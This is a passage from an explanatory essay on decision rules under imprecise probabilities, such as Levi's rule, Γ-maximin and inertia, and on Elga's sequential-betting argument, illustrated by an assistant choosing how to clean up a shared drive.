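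Both models satisfy a weaker form of consistency. If an agent picks x when the only options are x and y, and also picks x from a large menu containing y, it never picks y from any subset of that menu that contains both. Ties aside, Levi's rule also satisfies this condition. So if adding A to the menu makes the assistant switch from C to B, adding more options cannot make it switch back to C.

It makes sense that A and B exclude C only jointly, because the lottery between A and B that beats C doesn't exist without A. If menus always included every lottery, Levi's rule would agree with Γ-maximin and satisfy α, so the switch would disappear. The rule violates α because it counts A and B together against C, although the assistant can carry out only one of them.

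A new option can carry information, but that doesn't justify the switch to archiving. Manzini and Mariotti (2004) note in *Rationalizing Boundedly Rational Choice* that the same pattern of choices can arise in an example by Luce and Raiffa, in which a diner's ranking of two dishes depends on whether a third is available. Permission to delete files might likewise suggest that the user wants space. That would be a reason to raise w, which counts against archiving, and Levi's rule switches to archiving without any change in w.

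An agent in unresolved conflict has no overall ranking for α to protect, so violating α isn't irrational in itself, but it has a practical drawback. An assistant that doesn't think of deletion compresses the logs and gains 2 points for certain, while one that searches more thoroughly archives everything and may lose 2. Anyone who can add options to the menu can cause the same change. Manzini and Mariotti (2008) show that, in their model, adding options can leave an agent with something it would reject in a direct comparison, while removing options it didn't pick never makes the outcome worse by that standard.

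### Small changes in a score

Suppose C is worth x points whatever the user wants, and define a rule's guaranteed value as the security level of the option it picks. Under Levi's rule, the guaranteed value jumps from −2 to about 3.38 when x reaches 44/13, where C becomes E-admissible. An assistant that misestimates x by 0.1 could therefore miss out on more than 5 guaranteed points.

Γ-maximin's guaranteed value has no such jump. It is x when x is at least 0, and 0 when x is negative, because the assistant then does nothing. More generally, if every score changes by at most δ, each option's worst score changes by at most δ, and so does the highest of those worst scores.

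However, Γ-maximin's choice can change abruptly. In an example from Bradley, one bet on a coin of unknown bias pays £1 if the next toss lands heads. Another pays £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads, plus a tiny sum whatever happens. Γ-maximin picks the second bet because its worst expected value is the tiny sum, while the first bet's is zero. Yet if the chance of heads is 0.77, the first bet is worth about 77p and the second about 7p. Levi's rule also picks the second bet, since both are E-admissible. Minimax regret avoids this mistake by picking the first bet.

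The guaranteed value still jumps when the assistant applies minimax regret or breadth of support to the E-admissible options. Under minimax regret, the assistant switches from A to C at x = 3.38, and the guaranteed value rises from −4 to 3.38. Under breadth of support, it switches at about x = 5.78, where C becomes best over more of the range than A, and the guaranteed value rises from −4 to 5.78. Under expected value at w = 0.5, it switches at x = 4, and the guaranteed value rises from −4 to 4.

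A designer can reduce the jump under Levi's rule by making the first test less strict. Under the graded version of E-admissibility from Jansen and colleagues, with ε at 0.3, C passes once x reaches about 1.54, and the guaranteed value rises by about 3.5 points instead of 5.4. The jump disappears when ε reaches 0.55, but the assistant then always picks the option with the highest security level in this example, as it would under Γ-maximin.

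An inertia rule that starts at N produces no jump in guaranteed value here, because the assistant moves to C as soon as x is above 0. The jump can be large when the status quo is uncertain. If the assistant has already scheduled the deletion, it rejects an option that scores 11.9 if the user wants space and 50 if the user wants records. It accepts an option that scores 12.1 and 50, which raises its guaranteed value from −4 to 12.1.

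### More doubt about the user

For a fixed menu, more precise beliefs can only shrink the set of E-admissible options, and adding candidates can only enlarge it. Decadt and colleagues accordingly describe larger sets of probabilities as more conservative, meaning that the agent rejects fewer options. Under inertia, by contrast, a move has to be better under every candidate, so an extra candidate can only remove permitted moves.

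Suppose the assistant starts to suspect that a colleague is working from the drive this week. If the suspicion is correct, deletion and archiving would each score −10, compressing the logs would score −1, and doing nothing would score 0. Let v be the highest probability the assistant permits for this possibility, and suppose it also permits every division of the remaining probability between space and records.

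| Value of v | E-admissible options | Levi's rule | Moves from N that inertia allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2/15 | A, B | B | C |
| 2/15 to 2/3 | A, B, C | C | C |
| Above 2/3 | N, A, B, C | N | none |

As doubt grows, E-admissibility goes from permitting two options to all four, while inertia goes from permitting one move to none. The final choices can still agree, because Levi's rule also applies its worst-case test. In the last row, both rules end at N.

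In the middle row, Levi's rule has a guaranteed value of −2 when there is no colleague to worry about. If v is 1/4, the guaranteed value rises to 1.25, because the extra doubt makes C E-admissible. Oddly, the assistant's worst case improves even though it has become less sure about its user. This can't happen under Γ-maximin, since a larger set of candidates can only lower security levels or leave them unchanged. Γ-maximin's guaranteed value falls from 2 to 1.25.

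Under inertia, doubt also keeps a bad status quo in place. An assistant that has already scheduled the deletion keeps it scheduled when the colleague becomes a possibility, even though deletion would score −10 in that case. Every alternative is still worse than deletion if the user wants space, and adding a candidate can't change that.

The way an agent divides its candidates can change its choice even when the division adds no real doubt. Suppose the assistant splits "the user wants records" into "for tax" and "for family history" and gives each the same scores as before. Security, regret and inertia are unaffected. Breadth of support now picks B instead of A, because B is best both when tax is certain to be the reason and when family history is. This raises B's maximal extent from 0.46 to 1. The uniform extent also favours B. Giving every candidate equal weight has the same effect, since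 the weight on space falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and archiving becomes the better option.

### Zero points and units

The comparisons so far assume that a point means the same under both candidates, which ordinary utility theory doesn't justify. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021) explains that expected utility theory fixes a person's utility function only up to a positive linear transformation, so adding a constant to every score or multiplying every score by a positive number leaves the person's preferences unchanged. Many welfare economists respond by assuming that they can compare different people's utilities. An agent with several candidates needs a similar assumption to compare losses under different candidates.

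Three changes to the shared drive's scores show how much depends on this, though each keeps the options in the same order under both candidates.

| Change | New scores for A | New scores for B | Security | Breadth of support | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12, −4 | −2, 8 | B | A | A |
| Add 10 to every score if the user wants records | 12, 6 | −2, 18 | A | A | A |
| Triple every score if the user wants space | 36, −4 | −6, 8 | A | A | A |
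| Double every score if the user wants records | 12, −8 | −2, 16 | B | B | B |

A and B remain the only E-admissible options throughout. Adding 10 under one candidate raises every option's expected value by the same amount at any given w, so the best option stays the best. Breadth and regret don't change, because they depend only on differences between options. The addition does affect security, because security compares A's score if the user wants records with B's score if the user wants space.

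Multiplying one candidate's scores has the same effect on expected values as giving that candidate more weight. Doubling the scores for records moves the point where A and B are equal from w = 0.46 to w = 0.63, so B becomes best over most of the range. Both options remain E-admissible because the assistant permits every weight. If it permitted only weights from 0.5 to 1, only A would be E-admissible before the doubling, and both A and B would be afterwards.

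An inertia rule gives the same result on whether to move after all three changes. Because it compares two scores under the same candidate, an added constant cancels out and a positive multiplier can't reverse their order. From N, the assistant may move only to C, whichever scales it uses. But the scales matter again if the assistant uses security or regret to choose among several allowed moves, or if it tests moves at a restricted range of weights instead of under each candidate. For example, with w between 0.3 and 0.7, deletion beats N at every weight on the original scale, but not at every weight after the assistant triples the scores for records.

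Scoring every option against the no-op fixes the zero points. If 10 is added to every score for records, N scores 10 there, and subtracting N's score from each option restores the original numbers, so Levi's rule picks B again. But the designer still has to decide that N is the right baseline. If deletion is the baseline, A scores 0 and 0, B scores −14 and 12, and security picks A. The baseline option always becomes a sure 0, so if scores are measured from the status quo, Γ-maximin abandons the status quo in exactly the same cases as inertia does, as already happens with N.

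The no-op can't fix the units, because its score stays 0 when the assistant triples a candidate's scores. One remedy is to rescale each candidate so that the gap between its best and worst scores on the menu is 1. The original gaps are 14 points for space and 12 for records. After rescaling, A's worst score is −0.33 and B's is −0.14, so Levi's rule picks B. If the menu also includes wiping the whole drive, which scores 10 if the user wants space and −100 if the user wants records, the gap for records grows to 108, A's worst score rises to −0.04, and Levi's rule picks A. The assistant now deletes the files because the menu gained an option that is worse than deletion under both candidates, so this remedy for the units creates a new violation of property α.

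A better remedy would use a unit that matters equally under both candidates and doesn't depend on the menu, such as a minute of the user's time. If a wasted minute annoys someone who wants space as much as someone who wants records, the assistant can express both columns in minutes. This still assumes something about users, but a designer can state and examine the assumption.

### Asking under the same tests

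A correct answer from the user removes most of these difficulties, because the assistant then needs only one candidate. The best option under that candidate doesn't depend on zero points or units, and removing options the assistant wouldn't have picked doesn't change it. If asking loses c points, it guarantees 8 − c on the original menu, and a small change in any score changes that guarantee by at most the same amount.

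Asking also prevents the switch from C to B when c is low. With only B and C available, an assistant following Levi's rule compresses the logs without asking, because asking would gain nothing if the user wants space. When deletion is also available, the assistant asks if c is below 6.46.

The decision to ask changes more easily than what the assistant does after the answer. If somebody adds 10 to every score for records, the assistant following Levi's rule stops asking at c = 6 instead of 6.46, because the change raises deletion's security level to 6. A new candidate, such as a colleague using the drive, can have a larger effect. If the permitted probabilities for that candidate go up to 1, then under Levi's rule, Γ-maximin or inertia from N, the assistant does nothing instead of asking, however small c is, because the message would be wasted if a colleague were using the drive. If they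 go up to only 0.5, asking has an expected score of at least 4 − c, so it beats doing nothing at every permitted weight when c is below 4.

Showing the user the whole menu can also reintroduce menu effects. For *Categorize Then Choose*, Manzini and Mariotti had 158 participants choose among payment plans, each worth €48 in instalments over nine months. The choices were hypothetical for 56 of them. The experiment offered every subset of four plans, so it could compare choices from pairs with choices from larger menus. A majority of participants were inconsistent, mostly because their choices from larger menus contradicted their choices between pairs, though a large majority satisfied the weaker condition that Levi's rule also meets. Asking the user what they want without listing options avoids this source of instability.

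The table compares the schemes on all these tests, taking asking to mean a question that the user answers correctly.

| Scheme | Removing unpicked options | Guaranteed value after a small change in scores | Adding candidates | Moving a zero point | Changing a unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levi's rule | Can change the choice | Can jump | Admits more options; guaranteed value can rise or fall | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |
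| E-admissibility, then regret | Can change the choice | Can jump | Admits more options | No effect | Can change the choice |
| E-admissibility, then breadth | Can change the choice | Can jump | Even a duplicate can change the choice | No effect | Can change the choice |
| Expected value at one weighting | No effect | Can jump | Requires new weights | No effect | Can change the choice |
| Γ-maximin | No effect | No jump | Guaranteed value can't rise | Can change the choice | Can change the choice |
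| Inertia, on whether to move | No effect if the status quo stays the same | No jump from N to C; can jump from A | Can only remove moves | No effect | No effect if it compares candidate by candidate |
| Asking | No effect after the answer | No jump while it asks | Question must cover them; can stop the assistant asking | Can affect whether it asks | Can affect whether it asks |

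## Sequences of choices

An assistant that works for the same user for weeks makes many choices, and a rule that makes each one reasonably can still produce a poor series of choices. Adding up its choices over several menus exposes faults that no single menu shows.

### Two bets on the same coin

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes two bets that someone offers one straight after the other. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both are on one toss of a coin of unknown bias:

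- *Tails bet:* lose 10 on heads, win 15 on tails.
- *Heads bet:* win 15 on heads, lose 10 on tails.

The agent knows that both offers are coming and learns nothing about the coin between them. Taking both bets guarantees 5, since one wins 15 and the other loses 10.

Let q be the probability of heads, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1. The tails bet is worth 15 − 25q and the heads bet 25q − 10, so either could be worth as little as −10, while refusing is worth 0. An agent that compares worst cases therefore refuses the tails bet and then the heads bet. An agent with inertia also refuses both, because each bet does worse than no bet on one of the two outcomes, so both agents end with 0.

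The result changes if the agent chooses among whole plans. Taking both bets has the highest security level, 5. It is E-admissible because it is the best plan when q is between 0.4 and 0.6. It is also the only plan that beats taking neither bet whether the coin lands heads or tails. Γ-maximin, Levi's rule and inertia therefore all select it.

The agent can also choose step by step with foresight, predicting its own later choices and counting any bet it already holds. If it has taken the tails bet, adding the heads bet turns a possible loss of 10 into a certain gain of 5, so under Γ-maximin it adds the heads bet. If it has not taken the tails bet, it refuses the heads bet. Its first choice is therefore between a certain gain of 5 and no gain, so it takes both bets.

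Foresight doesn't help an agent that follows inertia. Once it holds the tails bet, adding the heads bet would lose it 10 points on tails, so it keeps the tails bet alone. If it foresees this before taking the tails bet, it compares that bet alone with no bet, finds that the bet is worse on heads, and refuses it.

| Rule | Each bet on its own | Step by step with foresight | Whole plans |
|---|---|---|---|
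| Γ-maximin | Neither | Both | Both |
| Levi's rule | Neither | Both | Both |
| Inertia, starting with no bet | Neither | Neither | Both |
| E-admissibility, then regret | Both | Both | Both |
| E-admissibility, then breadth | Both | Both | One bet alone |
| Expected value at q = 0.5 | Both | Both | Both |

Breadth of support performs worst when applied to whole plans. Taking either bet alone is the best plan over 0.4 of the range, while taking both is best over only 0.2, so choosing by breadth means taking only one bet and losing the guarantee that comes from taking both.

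The shared drive can produce the same problem. Suppose one user has two drives and wants the same thing on both. On the first, the assistant can only delete old files (A) or do nothing (N). On the second, it can only archive them (B) or do nothing. If the assistant compares worst cases one drive at a time, it does nothing on either. Deleting on the first drive and archiving on the second would score 12 − 2 = 10 if the user wants space and −4 + 8 = 4 if the user wants records.

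### Elga's argument for precise probabilities

Elga uses the two bets to argue that a perfectly rational agent never has a set of probabilities:

1. Anyone who allows such sets must explain how they constrain choice.
2. A perfectly rational agent that cares only about money, knows that both bets are coming and doesn't change its opinion in between will take at least one of them.
3. Permissive rules, which allow any option that some distribution in the set supports, let the agent refuse both.
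4. Strict rules, which turn the set into exact betting prices, defeat the purpose of having a set.
5. Rules that link choices over time make unreasonable demands.
6. No satisfactory rule is left, so perfect rationality requires a single probability.

An agent with a single probability q always takes at least one of the bets, as the second premise requires. It takes the tails bet if q is below 0.6 and the heads bet if q is above 0.4, and every value of q meets at least one of these conditions. Elga gives no further argument for the premise, but asks the reader to imagine someone refusing both bets and to agree that this is irrational.

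One strict rule values a bet using the midpoint of the agent's probability range. With a range of 10% to 80%, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens is worth exactly $45. Elga finds it odd that evidence too vague to support an exact probability should determine an exact price.

Elga considers three ways to link choices over time. In the first, acting narrows the agent's opinion, so refusing the tails bet raises the agent's lowest probability of heads to 60%. But someone who puts on a rain poncho would then also have to become confident of rain, although their choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather. In the second, an agent that refuses the tails bet plans to take the heads bet and sticks to that plan. In the third, the agent may refuse either bet but not both.

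Elga argues against both planning and judging sequences with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. In one case, Sally is offered the heads bet after refusing the tails bet. In the other, she is offered the heads bet without ever having been offered the tails bet. Accepting the heads bet has the same consequences in both cases, and so does refusing it, so Elga holds that she must be under the same rational requirements in both.

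### The replies

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, objects that an agent shouldn't value each bet separately when its total payoff depends on both choices. He adds conditions to Elga's second premise: the agent knows its own set of probabilities and is certain that it will choose rationally later, remember its first choice and keep the same opinion of the coin. Under these conditions, an agent that uses Γ-maximin never refuses both bets.

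The proof has two cases. Let a be the lowest probability of heads in the set.

- If a is above 0.4, the heads bet is worth more than 0 at every permitted probability, so an agent that refused the tails bet would take the heads bet.
- If a is 0.4 or less, refusing the tails bet has a worst value of at most 0, and taking it has a worst value of at least 5. The agent therefore takes it.

Chandler also proves that E-admissibility and maximality can still permit two refusals. Suppose the agent is offered the tails bet first and gives itself a 50% chance of later taking the heads bet, whether or not it takes the tails bet. If one permitted distribution makes heads certain, then under that distribution refusing the tails bet is worth 7.5 and taking it is worth −2.5, so refusing is E-admissible. The agent may then refuse the heads bet too, if another permitted distribution makes tails certain.

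Sahlin and Weirich independently defend Γ-maximin in *Unsharp sharpness*. Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that the rule avoids his original criticism when the agent has foresight, but points out that it has trouble with free information.

These defences work only if the agent can predict its own choices. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, argues that agents with imprecise probabilities usually can't. Suppose someone is offered a ticket for 45 cents that pays $1 if it rains in London at midday on a date years away. They might accept or refuse on a whim. They could take the bet at ten o'clock, learn that the bookmaker had lost the slip, and refuse the same bet five minutes later. An agent like this can't predict at the first bet what it will do at the second.

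The objection is weaker against an assistant that always applies the same second criterion, because the assistant can predict its later choice by applying that criterion to the options it expects to have. The objection applies fully to an assistant that picks at random among E-admissible options. Levi's rule has an advantage over plain E-admissibility here, because its security test makes the later choice predictable unless the security levels are equal.

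In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they consider a rule legitimate if it merely permits the agent to refuse both bets, and would reject only rules that force a sure loss. They also observe that Elga's argument, if it worked, would show that no two goods are ever incomparable, which seems too strong.

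Their distinction plausibly explains what makes an agent irrational, but it is less reassuring to a user, who loses the same 5 points whether the rule required the refusals or only allowed them.

Other philosophers have proposed rules that make the two bets come out right. Bradley (2019), in *A Counterexample to Three Imprecise Decision Theories*, compares three:

- Sarah Moss has the agent identify with one distribution in its set and rarely switch.
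- Susanna Rinard calls a series of choices definitely impermissible if no distribution in the set supports it.
- Rohan Sud has the agent avoid any step that belongs to a series that no distribution supports.

*How to be imprecise and yet immune to sure loss* discusses a related proposal by Richard Bradley, in which the agent adopts a precise probability when it needs to decide and drops it afterwards. The problem returns if the agent drops the probability too soon. For example, an agent that uses q = 0.7 for the tails bet and q = 0.3 for the heads bet values each at −2.5 and refuses both.

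Bradley objects that the rules of Moss, Rinard and Sud can't account for the common choices from the Ellsberg urn when the agent makes them in sequence. Suppose there are two draws, with the first ball put back, and each winning bet pays 1. The agent bets on "red" or "black" for the first draw, and on "black or yellow" or "red or yellow" for the second. Let b be the probability of black. The common choices, "red" and then "black or yellow", have a total expected value of 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. The total is 4/3 − b for "red" and then "red or yellow", and 2/3 + b for "black" and then "black or yellow". One of these two totals is above 1 unless b is 1/3, and a slightly larger prize for black removes that exception.

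Γ-maximin with foresight makes the common choices and also takes both of Elga's bets. But Bradley thinks it gives up too much, because it ranks every option, and a main reason for using sets of probabilities was to leave some options unranked.

### Paying to avoid free information

In his errata, Elga credits Teddy Seidenfeld with first showing, in 2004, that Γ-maximin sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. This seems perverse, because an agent can always receive free information and ignore it.

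Suppose a folder on the shared drive is corrupted, and its backup is as likely to be intact as damaged. The scores don't depend on what the user wants:

| Option | Backup intact | Backup damaged | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the folder | 11 | 1 | 6 |
| Rebuild it by hand | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Leave it alone | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The assistant should restore the folder. Before it does, a colleague who knows both the state of the backup and the user's wishes offers a free remark. The colleague will say "match" if the backup is intact and the user wants space, or if the backup is damaged and the user wants records. Otherwise the colleague will say "mismatch".

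Suppose the user wants space with probability w, independently of whether the backup is intact. Then the probability that the backup is intact is w after "match" and 1 − w after "mismatch". The assistant permits every w from 0 to 1, so hearing either word widens its probability for an intact backup from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this dilation.

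After the remark, restoring could be worth as little as 1 point and rebuilding as little as 0, so an assistant using Γ-maximin leaves the folder alone and gets 4. Without the remark, it would restore the folder and expect 6. An assistant that foresees this would give up anything less than 2 points to stop the colleague from making the remark.

E-admissibility avoids this. Let p be the probability that the backup is intact. Restoring is worth 1 + 10p and rebuilding 10 − 10p, and the better of the two is always worth at least 5.5. Leaving the folder alone is therefore not E-admissible, for the same reason as the sure 0.4 in the earlier one-shot example. The assistant may restore the folder after either remark and keep its expected 6 points. Levi's rule requires it to, because restoring has a better worst case than rebuilding (1 against 0), so it has no reason to give up points to avoid hearing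 a remark.

Now suppose rebuilding is impossible. Leaving the folder alone becomes E-admissible after either remark, because it beats restoring when p is below 0.3. The security test then selects it, with 4 points against 1 for restoring. An assistant that follows Levi's rule now expects 4 points if it listens and 6 if it doesn't, so it too would give up points to avoid the remark. E-admissibility alone still permits the assistant to listen and restore.

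Adding security as a second criterion therefore brings the fault back in some decision trees. Bradley traces Γ-maximin's trouble with information to its violation of the independence axiom, citing Seidenfeld's 1988 work among others. The ranking by security in Levi's rule violates the same axiom, but the fault doesn't appear when the E-admissibility test removes the safe option first.

Levi accepted the wider problem of sequences. Elga reports that Levi held that an agent need not choose by the same distribution in two different decisions, and that requiring this would impose "an excessive rigidity" on its judgements over time. This reply suits the two bets, where E-admissibility permits a poor pair of choices but doesn't require it. It is weaker for the corrupted folder, because Levi's rule with foresight requires the assistant to pay, even though listening and then restoring the folder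 whatever the colleague says would be better at every w.

Giving up points for silence makes sense given what the assistant will do later. If it will certainly leave the folder alone after hearing the remark, silence is worth 2 points to it. But it has no way to make its later choices follow its present plan.

### Trading in a circle

Bewley's inertia guards against a losing series of exchanges known as a money pump. Suppose the assistant has scheduled the improved deletion, A+ (13, −3), and someone suggests archiving (B) instead. The two are incomparable, so the assistant may switch. Someone then suggests the original deletion (A), which is also incomparable with B, so the assistant may switch again. If it makes both switches, it has exchanged A+ for A and lost a point whatever the user wants.

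An assistant that settles each incomparable pair with a fair coin makes both switches a quarter of the time. Security prevents the second switch, because B has the better worst case. Inertia prevents the first switch, because B doesn't beat A+ if the user wants space.

Inertia can keep an agent from a better option that it can reach only through an incomparable one. Suppose the second suggestion is a further improved deletion, scoring 14 and −2, and the assistant can reach it only by switching to B first. If the assistant considers one switch at a time, inertia keeps it at A+, although the two switches together would gain a point under each candidate. The two bets have the same structure, because the agent has to hold one risky bet before it can hold the safe pair.

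Alternatively, the assistant could switch freely between incomparable options but never take one that is worse, under every candidate, than an option it has already turned down. It may exchange A+ for B, but it can't then exchange B for A, because it has given up A+, which is better than A. It may still exchange B for the further improved deletion. Brian Weatherson's principle "Caprice", which Elga cites as one source for the proposal about sequences, is similar, and Sami Petersen and Elliott Thornley have since defended rules of this kind.

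The rule never forces the assistant to take an option worse than another on its current menu. If x is worse than A under every candidate, and A is worse than A+, then x is also worse than A+, so any ban that covers A also covers x. If every option on the menu is worse than something the assistant once refused, the rule needs an exception that allows the best option on the menu.

With the two bets, the result depends on what counts as an option the agent has turned down. If only single options count, an agent that refused the tails bet may also refuse the heads bet, because having no bet isn't worse than having the tails bet alone. If whole plans count, then by refusing the tails bet the agent also turned down the sure 5 from taking both bets. Refusing the heads bet too would leave it with 0, which is worse, so it has to take the heads bet.

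An assistant can follow inertia knowing only its current position, but to follow this rule it needs a record of the options it has refused. An assistant that loses its history between sessions could switch from A+ to B on Monday and from B to A on Tuesday without noticing that it had given up A+ for A.

Elga's objection about Sally also applies here, because the rule treats her differently depending on what she has refused, although her present options have the same consequences whatever she has refused. A designer can answer that the user cares about the total over the series, and that remembering past refusals improves it. This explains why someone would build an assistant with such a rule, even if the assistant has no reason of its own to follow it when choosing.

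### Plans and single steps

An assistant that maximises expected value at one weighting, and updates that weighting on what it learns, takes the same actions whether it chooses a whole plan in advance or chooses each step as it comes, apart from ties and situations with probability zero. If the best plan contained a step that wasn't best when the assistant reached it, replacing that step would produce a better plan.

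E-admissibility has part of this property. If a plan is best under some w, the rest of the plan is still best under the updated w at every point the assistant might reach. The assistant can therefore work backwards from the last choices, discarding whatever is not best under any w, without losing any E-admissible plan. It still has to test the complete plans that survive. For example, refusing the tails bet is best at q = 0.8 and refusing the heads bet is best at q = 0.2, but no single q makes both refusals best.

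Nathan Huntley and Matthias Troffaes proved that this way of working backwards finds the right plans for E-admissibility and maximality, but can fail for Γ-maximin. In the corrupted folder example, the best whole plan under Γ-maximin is to listen to the colleague and restore the folder whatever the colleague says, which is worth 6 at every w. But an assistant working backwards with Γ-maximin rejects restoring after "match" and again after "mismatch", so it never considers that plan.

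If the rule for plans and the rule for steps conflict, the assistant needs a way to keep to the plan. It must know in advance roughly which menus it will face, remember what it decided, and give the plan priority when its usual rule would lead to a different choice.

Elga doubts that a rational agent can give a plan this priority. He finds "Don't break plans!" no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors if breaking the plan does no harm that the agent cares about. Defenders of resolute choice, such as David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, reply that agents who keep to their plans do better at getting what they want. Michael Bratman objects that resolute choice resembles following a rule for its own sake after the rule has stopped being useful.

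Inertia is a simpler mechanism if the status quo is what the assistant plans to do, as in Bewley's surprise version. Suppose the plan is to take both bets. After taking the tails bet, the assistant could drop the heads bet, but that would be worse if the coin lands heads, so it takes the heads bet too. In the corrupted folder case, leaving the folder alone is not better at every p than restoring it, so the assistant restores it after either remark. The assistant can choose a plan by another rule and then use inertia to keep to it.

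Keeping to a plan is risky if a later step might become impossible. Suppose the assistant plans to delete on the first drive and archive on the second, but there is a probability s that it won't be able to do the second job. If the user wants records, the plan is worth −4 + 8(1 − s), which is positive only if s is below 0.5. Archiving first is safer. The plan can then have a negative value only if the user wants space, in which case it is worth −2 + 12(1 − s). This is positive if s is below 5/6, and an interruption after the first job could cause a loss of 2 instead of 4.

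### One question at the start, or one at every step

Asking the user what they want would resolve the uncertainty about both drives, but an assistant that applies a worst-case test to each drive separately never asks. Each message loses c points. If the assistant asks about the first drive and the user wants records, it then does nothing and scores −c, which is worse than the 0 it would score by doing nothing without asking. The same is true on the second drive if the user wants space. Under either Levi's rule or Γ-maximin, the assistant leaves both drives alone and sends no message, however small c is.

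If the agent considers both drives together, asking once scores 12 − c if the user wants space and 8 − c if the user wants records. Doing both jobs without asking scores 10 or 4. Under Γ-maximin, the agent therefore asks when c is below 4. Under Levi's rule, it asks when c is below 3.5, because above that limit asking isn't best at any w. Asking again on the second drive would lose another c and add nothing.

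Unlike the colleague's remark, a correct answer about what the user wants never gives the assistant a reason to give something up to avoid hearing it. The answer leaves only one candidate, and the option the assistant then takes scores at least as well under that candidate as any option it would have chosen without the answer.

Asking repeatedly can be worthwhile if the user's wishes change. Suppose the assistant works on ten drives with the original four options, and on each drive after the first there is a 10% chance that the user wants the opposite of what they first said. If the first answer was "space", each change makes the assistant delete where it should have archived, which loses 12 points. Over nine drives, the expected loss is 9 × 0.1 × 12 = 10.8 points. Asking nine more questions loses 9c points, so asking every time is better if c is below 1.2. If the first answer was "records",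 each change loses 14 points and the limit on c is 1.4.

A human who approves each step separately can fall into the same trap as the assistant. Suppose a user cares about both space and records and accepts a change only if it is better for both. If the assistant asks about each drive separately, the user refuses deletion on the first and archiving on the second, because neither change alone is better for both. If the assistant proposes the two jobs together, the user accepts, because the combination gains 10 on one measure and 4 on the other. The assistant can propose this only if it knows about both drives when it asks.
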